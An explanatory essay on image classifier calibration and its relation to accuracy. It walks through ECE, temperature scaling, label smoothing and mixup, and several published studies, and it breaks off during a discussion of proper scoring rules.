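# Whether the calibration of image classifiers is independent of their accuracy, and why it matters for safety

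## What calibration is, and how a classifier can be accurate without it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "toad". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which also give every label on the list a number between 0 and 1. The largest of these numbers is called the confidence, and people commonly read it as the chance that the chosen label is right. A classifier is calibrated if this reading is correct. If a calibrated classifier labels a thousand pictures with 80% confidence, about 800 of those labels are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the traditional example of a weather forecast, in which it should rain on roughly 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain.

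Calibration matters wherever a person or machine acts on a classifier's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network cannot tell with confidence whether there is an obstruction ahead. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example, in which a physician reviews the images that the classifier labels with low confidence. If a hospital skips this review for images above 99% confidence, it relies on at most about 1% of the unreviewed labels being wrong. High accuracy does not guarantee this, because a classifier that is right on 95% of all images could still be wrong on 4% of those above 99% confidence.

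Large studies disagree about whether more accurate classifiers are better calibrated, worse calibrated, or neither. The answer determines whether developers can improve calibration just by building more accurate classifiers, or have to measure it and work on it separately.

### From raw outputs to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier network produces one raw number per label, called a logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one. For *K* labels with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of label *k* is

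$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives three labels logits of 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which total 63.0. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier picks the first label, with a confidence of 0.87.

Accuracy is the share of images for which the label picked this way is correct. It depends only on which logit is largest. If the logits had been 40, 20 and 0, the classifier would have picked the same label with a confidence of almost exactly 1, and its accuracy would have been the same. Two networks can therefore pick the same label for every image but with very different confidence.

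Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but softmax does not ensure that 87% of the labels predicted with a confidence of 0.87 are correct. Checking this requires labelled images. Training does encourage calibration. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and a forecaster minimizes its expected value by reporting the true probabilities. A network that reached the minimum of this loss with unlimited data would therefore be perfectly calibrated. Real networks have limited data and overfit to it, and Minderer and colleagues note that a loss of this kind can then leave them poorly calibrated.

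### The definition, and how to check it

Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated when

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the label the classifier chose, $Y$ is the correct label and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. This means that among all the images that get confidence *p*, the fraction labelled correctly is *p*. Confidence above that fraction is overconfidence, and confidence below it is underconfidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a single classifier can be overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others. Calibration applies only to a set of predictions, because a single label is either right or wrong and so cannot show that 0.8 was the wrong confidence.

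This version is called top-label calibration because it concerns only the label the classifier picks. (Many authors call it "confidence calibration", and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reserves "top-label" for a stricter condition that also takes account of which label the classifier picked.) Calibration of the whole probability vector is much stricter. Among all images that get, say, the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the three labels must occur in those proportions. The difference can matter. Pavlovic describes two networks that have the same confidence in "no creature" on the same image but split the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal", and a self-driving car might well need to react differently to the two. But with many labels, hardly any two images get the same vector, so checking the full version is infeasible in practice,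 and researchers mostly settle for the top label.

Confidence takes a continuous range of values, so too few images share any exact value, such as 0.8137, to measure accuracy there. The standard solution is to sort the predictions into bins, for instance one for confidences between 0.8 and 0.9, and compute each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every bin on the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal are overconfident, since their accuracy is lower than their confidence, and bins above it are underconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions a bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a handful of images.

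The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and repairs the blind spot by weighting each bin by its size. With *n* predictions in *M* bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the accuracy in the bin, conf the mean confidence and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in it. Lower is better. Pavlovic works through a toy case with nine pictures and five bins, two of which stay empty:

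| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 0.545 | 1 of 2 | 0.045 | 2/9 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.688 | 3 of 4 | 0.063 | 4/9 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 0.867 | 2 of 3 | 0.200 | 3/9 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of about 0.104. The middle bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident. This is why comparing overall averages would be too lenient: mean confidence over all nine pictures is 0.716 and accuracy is 0.667, a difference of only 0.049, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. ECE takes the absolute gap within each bin, so they can't cancel between bins. (With so few pictures the result also depends heavily on where the bins happen to fall, a problem that does not fully go away with larger test sets.)

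### Four classifiers

If a classifier gives every image the same confidence, all its predictions fall in one bin, and its ECE is the difference between that confidence and its accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence on every image | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 60% | 0.95 | 0.35 |

A and B could agree on every label, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy could not tell them apart. C gets four images in ten wrong but is perfectly calibrated, so it is better calibrated than B. Neither accuracy nor calibration implies the other. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) make this point in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, where they call calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy".

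Accuracy limits calibration error in one way. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE of a purely overconfident classifier can't be larger than its classification error (one minus accuracy). If such a classifier is right 90% of the time, its ECE is at most 0.10 and can't reach D's 0.35. A very accurate network therefore looks fairly well calibrated partly because it has little room to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues found something similar in a network that reads house numbers from street photographs. Its ECE was only 0.44%, far below that of most of their other networks, but its classification error was only 1.98%, and they observed that the ratio of the two was comparable to what they saw elsewhere. This limit doesn't apply to underconfidence. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always gives confidence 0.30 has an ECE of 0.60.

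A and C both have an ECE of 0, yet their confidence carries no information about any particular image, because a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one get the same number. Pavlovic's version is a program that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 to every picture in a set of ten, seven of which show cats. Its ECE is 0 even though it ignores what the pictures show. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) describes this as a way to cheat. The constant predictor lacks refinement, which is roughly how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The same paper shows that networks of equal accuracy can differ in refinement as well as in calibration.

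In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed that a classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidence is the same for every image. They took a widely downloaded vision transformer, a network design adapted from language processing, that was right on 85.14% of their test images and had an ECE of 9.42%. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images that they had set aside, then used that estimate as the confidence for every other image. The predicted labels didn't change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%, but ECE fell to 0.18%. This would look like a large improvement in a table listing only accuracy and ECE, but other scores, including NLL and the Brier score, got much worse. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a classifier's confidence is useful.

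### Changing calibration without touching accuracy

Temperature scaling shows with an ordinary, working network what the four imaginary classifiers show on paper. Guo and colleagues proposed it as a repair, in the same 2017 paper in which they reported that the networks of the time were overconfident. It goes as follows:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on labelled images that it did not see in training, and keep the logits.
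3. Search for the one positive number *T*, the temperature, that gives the lowest NLL on those images when every logit is divided by *T* before the softmax.
4. Use the network with that division in place from then on.

For the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities at 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the logits become 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the logits become 8, 4 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.98. Very high temperatures push all the labels toward equal probability. Dividing the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the classifier picks the same label for every image and its accuracy stays the same.

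The search in step 3 has only one unknown and takes a fraction of a second. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the method reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, from 5.48% to 1.86% on the benchmark ImageNet. On the vision transformer that Chidambaram and Ge used, it reduced ECE from 9.42% to 2.59% and also improved NLL and the Brier score, which the constant confidence did not. The same operation can also make calibration worse. Dividing a well-calibrated network's logits by 10 ruins its calibration without changing any of the labels it predicts.

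Some other repairs lack this guarantee. Histogram binning, for example, usually fits a separate correction for each label, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* explains that separate corrections can change which label scores highest. On the same vision transformer, histogram binning cut accuracy from 85.14% to 82.03%. So although calibration can change while accuracy stays fixed, not every calibration method keeps accuracy fixed.

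### The test images

The probability in the definition of calibration is taken over images from some source, so the same network can be calibrated on one source and badly miscalibrated on another. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit a temperature and the images in the final test are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training images. This assumption may fail after deployment. Most of the research on this question uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a few test sets that differ from it in various ways.

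- **ImageNet** itself is the dataset behind the annual recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe. The common version has 1,000 labels, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that researchers typically test on the validation images because the labels of the official test set are not public.
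- **ImageNetV2** is a fresh set of 10,000 photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could; accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.
- **ImageNet-C**, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, consists of the ordinary validation images after 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and pixelation, each at five severities.
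- **ImageNet-R**, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 of the ImageNet labels.
- **ImageNet-A**, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), has 7,500 real photographs that made the cut because a particular network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.

### Three things "independent" can mean

The four classifiers prove that calibration and accuracy are *logically separable*, meaning that a classifier can have either without the other. Because this is a point of logic, no experiment could overturn it, but we can infer very little from it about whether the two tend to go together in real networks. Height and weight are separable in people too, since some tall people are light, yet taller people tend to weigh more.

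Testing whether accuracy and calibration are *uncorrelated across existing models* means measuring both on many networks and looking for a trend. The result can depend on which networks are in the sample, and it can change as new designs replace old ones.

A developer about to spend a year raising accuracy may instead want to know whether calibration is *unaffected by work on accuracy*. A correlation across existing networks doesn't answer that. For example, enlarging a network might always make it more accurate and worse calibrated, while each new design starts out better calibrated than the last. Across all the networks, the two tendencies could cancel and leave no correlation, even though every enlargement worsened calibration. Alternatively, the laboratories with the most accurate networks might also be the ones that use temperature scaling. Accuracy and calibration would then rise together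 across published models, even though the work on accuracy had not improved calibration. Establishing an effect takes an experiment that changes one ingredient of training, such as the depth of the network, holds the rest fixed, and measures accuracy and calibration before and after.

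## The view that more accurate networks are worse calibrated

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-label tasks. Networks then became far deeper and more accurate, and in 2017 Guo and colleagues started this debate when they found that the newer networks were no longer well calibrated.

Their main example uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, with 100 labels. LeNet, a five-layer network of a design from 1998, labelled 55.1% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 4.85%. A ResNet with 110 layers labelled 72.2% correctly and had an ECE of 16.53%. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's was far above it. The paper also gives results for three other networks of the time, and for all five after temperature scaling:

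| Network (CIFAR-100) | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 55.1% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 72.0% | 15.0% | 2.32% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 72.2% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 73.6% | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, with stochastic depth (training skips random layers) | 75.1% | 12.67% | 0.96% |

LeNet is by far the least accurate of the five networks and by far the best calibrated before scaling. But the pattern depends on LeNet, because among the other four, the two more accurate networks have lower ECEs than the two less accurate ones. The same holds for these designs on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten labels. On ImageNet the paper covers only two networks, a 161-layer DenseNet and a 152-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate by about a quarter of a percentage point and slightly better calibrated,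 with an ECE of 5.48% against 6.28%. The table is therefore good evidence that the networks of 2017 were worse calibrated than a network from 1998, but rather poor evidence that calibration gets worse with each gain in accuracy.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Guo and colleagues also ran experiments that varied a single ingredient of a network or its training, mostly on CIFAR-100.

- **Depth.** They trained ResNets with 64 filters per layer and varied the number of layers. Deeper networks could make fewer errors, but their ECE grew substantially.
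- **Width.** They fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters per layer, with the same result. Even the smallest networks in these two experiments were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network improved accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, whatever the learning rate.
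- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty during training that pulls a network's weights toward zero. Developers had come to use less of it. In a 110-layer ResNet, less weight decay meant worse calibration.

In the first three experiments, the change that improved accuracy worsened calibration, which fits the view well. With weight decay, however, accuracy was best at an intermediate amount, but calibration kept improving well beyond that point. Adding weight decay up to that amount therefore improves both, and the two conflict only beyond it.

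The paper says about these results that "we cannot claim causality". That is a little too cautious for the depth and width experiments, which held the rest of the design fixed. But those experiments used one small dataset and one family of networks, and they don't show why a larger network would be more overconfident.

### How training can push confidence past accuracy

Guo and colleagues propose an explanation based on the training loss, NLL. A network that gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.105 on that image. At 0.99 the loss is about 0.010, and at 0.999 about 0.001. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by making the network more confident, even on an image that the network already labels correctly.

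Early in training, a network reduces its loss mainly by classifying more images correctly. A large network eventually labels nearly all its training images correctly. After that, it can reduce the loss further by making its logits larger, for example by increasing the weights of its last layer. This raises its confidence on every image, including new images that it misclassifies.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that a network gives every training image logits of 4, 2 and 0, with the correct label always on top. It gives new test images the same logits, but for 28% of them the correct label is in second place. Now double all the logits:

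| | Logits 4, 2, 0 | Logits 8, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Training NLL | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Test accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Test NLL | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Test ECE | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The doubling clearly lowers the training loss, but on the test images it worsens NLL and calibration and leaves accuracy unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting to NLL without overfitting to classification error. It may also explain why network size and weight decay affect calibration. Larger logits reduce the training loss less for a small network that still mislabels many training images, because they increase its loss on those mistakes. Weight decay discourages large logits by penalizing large weights.

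The paper shows this happening in the 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and test error and test NLL immediately dropped. Test NLL then rose again while test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. The temperature needed to correct the network's confidence also rose during training. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-100. The network was underconfident at the start of training, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off, and it ended up overconfident.

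Larger logits alone can't explain the two points of accuracy that the ResNet gained, since doubling every logit changes no labels, so something else must have improved during the same epochs. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) suggest a link in *Socrates Loss*. Easy images keep contributing to the loss after the network has learned them, which widens the gap between the correct label's score and its rivals'. They write that the wider gap may improve accuracy, and that it brings overconfidence because nothing in the ordinary loss stops the logits from growing. This leaves open whether the accuracy gain depends on the wider gap. If it does, developers would face a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. If the accuracy gain and the growth of the logits only happen at the same time, better training could keep the gain and avoid the growth.

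A recent experiment favours the second possibility. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss. It reached 65.0% accuracy but had a very poor test NLL of 2.98, where assigning every label a probability of 1% would score 4.61. Temperature scaling reduced the NLL to 1.78. They then trained the same design with the same loss but updated the final layer more slowly than the rest. Accuracy rose to 70.5% and NLL fell to 1.08.

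NLL depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the five extra points of accuracy account for some of that fall. The ordinary network was also weaker than the 110-layer ResNet of 2017, which left more room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced accuracy by about half a point but improved NLL from 0.64 to 0.38. The method therefore doesn't improve accuracy on every dataset, but the CIFAR-100 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has to give up good probabilities to become more accurate.

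### The newer version: accurate but underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, revived the view with newer networks. They took six published networks and measured them on the ImageNet validation images. Three were older designs:

- **ResNet-50**, a 50-layer ResNet;
- **ViT**, the original Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence;
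- **Swin**, a transformer that works on patches within shifting windows.

The other three were more recent:

- **ConvNeXt**, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image, as ResNets do) with design ideas borrowed from transformers;
- **BEiT** and **EVA**, transformers that first learned from images with parts hidden.

The recent networks made fewer errors but had higher ECEs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, while ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. Calibration error still rose as classification error fell when the researchers used 25 or 50 bins instead of 15, and when they replaced ECE with RMS calibration error or the largest gap in any bin. This conflicts with the results of Minderer and colleagues, who had compared 180 networks and found the most recent among the best calibrated.

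Although this result resembles the 2017 finding, the recent networks are underconfident, whereas the 2017 ones were overconfident. If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 77%, roughly nine points below its accuracy. A hospital that reviews low-confidence images would review too few with the overconfident 2017 ResNet, and would waste time reviewing many reliable labels with a network like ConvNeXt.

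The mechanism from 2017, overfitting to NLL, raises confidence, so it can't explain why newer networks are underconfident. Something else in these networks must lower confidence by more. The most obvious candidates are two training techniques that have become common since 2017.

### How training recipes lower confidence

Ordinary training uses hard targets, meaning that the correct label has a target probability of 1 and every other label has a target of 0. Label smoothing moves a little of that probability to the other labels. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, give the new target for label *k* as

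$$y_k^{LS} = y_k(1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is the hard target, *K* is the number of labels and α sets the amount of smoothing. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the correct label's target is 0.9001 and every other label's is 0.0001. The loss is now lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by

$$\ln\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

Label smoothing, unlike training with hard targets, creates a point beyond which larger logits increase the training loss. Consistent with this, *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that smoothing leads to much smaller weights and signals in the last layer, and so to smaller logits.

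Müller and colleagues trained networks with and without label smoothing. On CIFAR-100, smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 56-layer ResNet from 15.0% to 2.4%, about as much as temperature scaling did. With α = 0.1, the accuracy of the same architecture rose from 72.1% to 72.7%. On ImageNet, smoothing reduced the ECE of an Inception-v4 network from 7.1% to 3.5%, while its accuracy stayed at 80.9%. A training choice can therefore greatly change a network's calibration with little or no change in its accuracy.

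The other technique, mixup, trains a network on blends of images. It takes two random training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, with targets $y_i$ and $y_j$, and combines them in a random proportion λ:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Thulasidasan and colleagues trained two networks this way on ImageNet. The networks were about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than with the other methods they compared, and better calibrated than with ordinary training. They also tested a version that blended the images but used only the label of the image with the larger share as the target. This version didn't have the calibration benefit, so the benefit seems to come from softening the targets, and blending the images isn't enough.

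Both techniques reduce overconfidence, but both can make networks underconfident instead. Thulasidasan and colleagues got the lowest ECE when the setting for mixup's strength was between 0.2 and 0.4. At high values the networks became underconfident and ECE rose again. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that, among the networks it compared, only those trained with mixup had higher accuracy than confidence on the test set. Averaging the predictions of several such networks made the underconfidence worse.

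ConvNeXt's published recipe applies both techniques strongly. According to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced the network, pre-training used label smoothing with α = 0.1, mixup at strength 0.8, and CutMix, a related technique that pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels. Hekler and colleagues used a version pre-trained on a larger ImageNet collection with about 22,000 labels, then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 labels. Fine-tuning kept label smoothing but dropped mixup and CutMix, so those two could have affected the final network only through pre-training.

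The same paper shows how much a recipe can do for accuracy. Training an unchanged ResNet-50 with the newer recipe raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. (The recipe has several other ingredients, such as erasing random patches of the training images, so smoothing and mixing deserve only part of the credit.)

A rough calculation suggests that label smoothing alone could produce most of ConvNeXt's underconfidence. Suppose that a network would be perfectly calibrated if trained with hard targets. If a label is correct with probability *p*, the confidence that minimizes the smoothed loss is $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha/K$, or about 0.9*p* here. A network that is right 86.2% of the time would then have an average confidence of about 77.6%, which is 8.6 points too low. This is close to ConvNeXt's ECE of 9.4%. The same reduction in confidence explains why smoothing *helped* the networks of Müller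 and colleagues, which would otherwise have been overconfident.

The match could be a coincidence. Real networks don't reach the minimum of their loss on new images, and Hekler and colleagues did not compare any network trained with and without smoothing. They list the design, the amount and variety of pre-training data, and the training recipe as possible causes, and say that separating them would take large training runs beyond the scope of their study. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection can't be the full explanation, because their ViT had it too. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found experimentally that changing the loss function alone can make a network underconfident, so the recipe is a plausible cause, though not a proven one.

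### What happens after temperature scaling

The main reply to this view is that a single fitted number removes most of the difference. Hekler and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the ImageNet validation images, used them to fit the corrections, and tested on the rest. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and ViT's from 3.8% to 2.1%:

| Network (ImageNet) | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
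|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The more accurate network is now also the better calibrated one, though the margin of half a percentage point is too small to conclude much from. ViT's earlier calibration advantage of more than five points has disappeared.

The same reversal appears in the 2017 results. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer ResNet had more than three times LeNet's ECE before scaling, but afterwards it had 1.26% against LeNet's 2.02%. Among the four newer networks in that comparison, ECE after scaling falls steadily as accuracy rises. This suggests that the networks' raw confidence was mostly on the wrong scale, too high in 2017 and too low in 2025, and that the scale is easy to correct.

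Defenders of the view can fairly reply that temperature scaling helps only if someone applies it and has fresh labelled images to fit it on. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that many widely used pre-trained networks are poorly calibrated and that suitable data for correcting them is often unavailable. A person who downloads ConvNeXt and uses its confidence without correction gets the 9.4%. Hekler and colleagues also found that none of the corrections they tried improved Swin's calibration much, and that corrections fitted on ordinary images become less reliable when the images change severely.

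More accurate networks can be worse calibrated as their developers release them, even if the same networks are not after temperature scaling. The comparison after scaling is more useful to a developer willing to collect a few thousand labelled images, and it gives little reason to expect that higher accuracy requires worse calibration.

Both sides of this argument rely on too few networks. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues compared two, and Hekler and colleagues compared six. Those six differ in design, pre-training and training recipe all at once, so we can't tell from a trend across them which difference matters, and replacing one or two of them might change the trend. The counterargument based on temperature scaling relies on the same few networks.

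## The view that gains in accuracy bring calibration with them

In 2021, four years after Guo and colleagues reported that newer networks were overconfident, Minderer and colleagues at Google made a much larger comparison, of 180 networks from 16 families. Networks in a family share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size. Each network labelled 79 sets of images: the ImageNet validation images, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, and the 75 combinations of damage and severity in ImageNet-C. The most accurate families of the time were also among the best calibrated, and the paper's introduction concludes that "further improvements in model accuracy will continue to benefit calibration".

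If gains in accuracy bring calibration with them, developers can work on accuracy alone. The study is the main evidence for this view, but much of what it found doesn't support it.

### Accurate and well calibrated at the same time

The comparison included ViT and MLP-Mixer, two designs that use no convolutions. MLP-Mixer consists of fully connected layers. The comparison also included BiT, a family of ResNets pre-trained on large labelled collections. Several networks from these three families were both more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and than the two ImageNet networks Guo and colleagues had tested.

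Temperature scaling had corrected most of the miscalibration found in 2017, so Minderer and colleagues also compared the networks after applying it. They fitted the temperature on a fifth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest. The newest designs were still better calibrated than the older ones, and the differences between families became clearer. At any given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiTs. BiTs in turn were better calibrated than SimCLR networks, which are ResNets first trained on unlabelled images, and ResNeXt-WSL networks, which are first trained on social media images with hashtags as labels.

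This is strong evidence that a highly accurate network doesn't have to be badly calibrated. The paper similarly concludes that there is no general trend for recent or highly accurate networks to be poorly calibrated. This is a weaker claim than the one in the introduction, because accuracy could fail to harm calibration without improving it.

### Size, data and training time

Developers can raise accuracy by making a network larger, by pre-training it on more images, or by pre-training it for longer. The study has results on all three:

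| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A larger ViT instead of a smaller one | 80.6% → 88.2% | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| Longer pre-training, BiT with 101 layers | 76.8% → 82.4% | 1.9% → 2.8% |
| More pre-training images, BiT with 50 layers | rose | 1.85% → 1.82% → 1.85% |
| More pre-training images, BiT with 101 layers | rose | 2.72% → 3.11% → 2.36% |

In most model families, larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger networks were both more accurate and better calibrated. The paper does not establish why.

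The rows on pre-training images compare networks pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, an increase of about 230-fold (the paper says 300-fold). Accuracy rose with more images, especially for the larger network. ECE after temperature scaling stayed almost the same for the smaller network and showed no consistent trend for the larger one.

These networks differed in training time as well as in the number of training images. The researchers therefore trained more BiTs, first varying the number of images with the training time fixed, then varying the training time with the number of images fixed. The number of images again had no consistent effect on calibration, while longer training raised accuracy and slightly raised ECE. These experiments are better evidence than a trend across published networks because they changed only one factor at a time.

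So on ordinary images, none of the three usual ways of raising accuracy reliably improved calibration. ECE rose by less than one point while accuracy rose by five to eight points, and in a simulated decision task the gain in accuracy clearly outweighed the loss of calibration. That loss may also be partly an artefact, since the direction of the trend among BiTs depends on how many bins the ECE uses. But at most, these results show that accuracy can be raised with little loss of calibration, which is weaker than the improvement claimed in the introduction.

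The large improvements in calibration came from switching model families. BiT models were worse calibrated than ViT models of the same accuracy, whatever their size or amount of pre-training data. One ResNeXt-WSL network was three percentage points more accurate than a small ViT but worse calibrated, with an ECE three points higher. Minderer and colleagues suggest that a model's design affects its calibration, and speculate that avoiding convolutions helps. If they are right, adopting a new design for its accuracy could improve or worsen calibration. The new designs of 2021 were usually well calibrated, but the newer ones that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025 were worse calibrated before temperature scaling.

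### Images unlike the training images

The view fits the evidence better under distribution shift. On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell and ECE rose as the damage to the images got worse, but both changed more slowly for larger networks. When the damage was severe, the larger networks in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling. The trend on undamaged images was the opposite. ViT and MLP-Mixer also lost calibration more slowly than the other families.

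The study calls a network Pareto-optimal if no other network is both more accurate and better calibrated. Networks that were Pareto-optimal on ordinary ImageNet images remained so on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

Across the shifted datasets, calibration error and classification error rose together. For some families, including ResNeXt-WSL, the relationship was close to a power law,

$$\text{ECE} = a \cdot (\text{classification error})^k$$

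where *a* and *k* are constants fitted to the family. If *k* were 1, halving the classification error would halve the ECE, and if *k* were 2, it would cut the ECE to a quarter.

Much of this correlation could arise even if gains in accuracy didn't improve calibration. Minderer and colleagues point out that random noise in a network's outputs would raise both its calibration error and its classification error, so some correlation is expected. An overconfident network's ECE also can't exceed its classification error, which leaves more room for miscalibration on harder images. And each point in their plots is one network on one dataset, so much of the trend could come from comparing easy images with hard ones. A developer can't choose to deploy a network on easier images. The reversed effect of size is better evidence for the view, because it comes from comparing networks on the same damaged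 images.

How accuracy relates to ECE across datasets also varies with the calibration method. *MVC-Bench* (2026) studied medical vision-language models, which learn from medical images and text together, and computed the correlation between accuracy and ECE separately for each network design and calibration method. Higher accuracy often went with lower ECE under temperature scaling, but consistently went with higher ECE under another method, ECCV_Penalty.

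One family in the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, behaved quite differently under shift. Its networks were underconfident on ordinary images, and their ECE could fall as the images became more damaged. Damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset some of their underconfidence. This was also the only family trained with label smoothing.

To test whether label smoothing was responsible, the researchers trained EfficientNets with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how badly damaged the images were. After temperature scaling, the networks trained without smoothing were the best calibrated at every level of damage. The researchers therefore recommend training without label smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards. Smoothing can raise accuracy, but a developer who uses it for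 that reason may lose some calibration that temperature scaling can't restore.

### Why ordinary training can produce calibration

The theoretical case for the view starts from the training loss. NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. This is easiest to see with squared error and two labels. Suppose that the first label is correct for a fraction *q* of some group of images, and a network gives it probability *v* on all of them. The expected squared error is

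$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network. The term before it is zero only if *v* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.6, the expected error is 0.25 for a network that reports 0.7 and 0.24 for one that reports 0.6.

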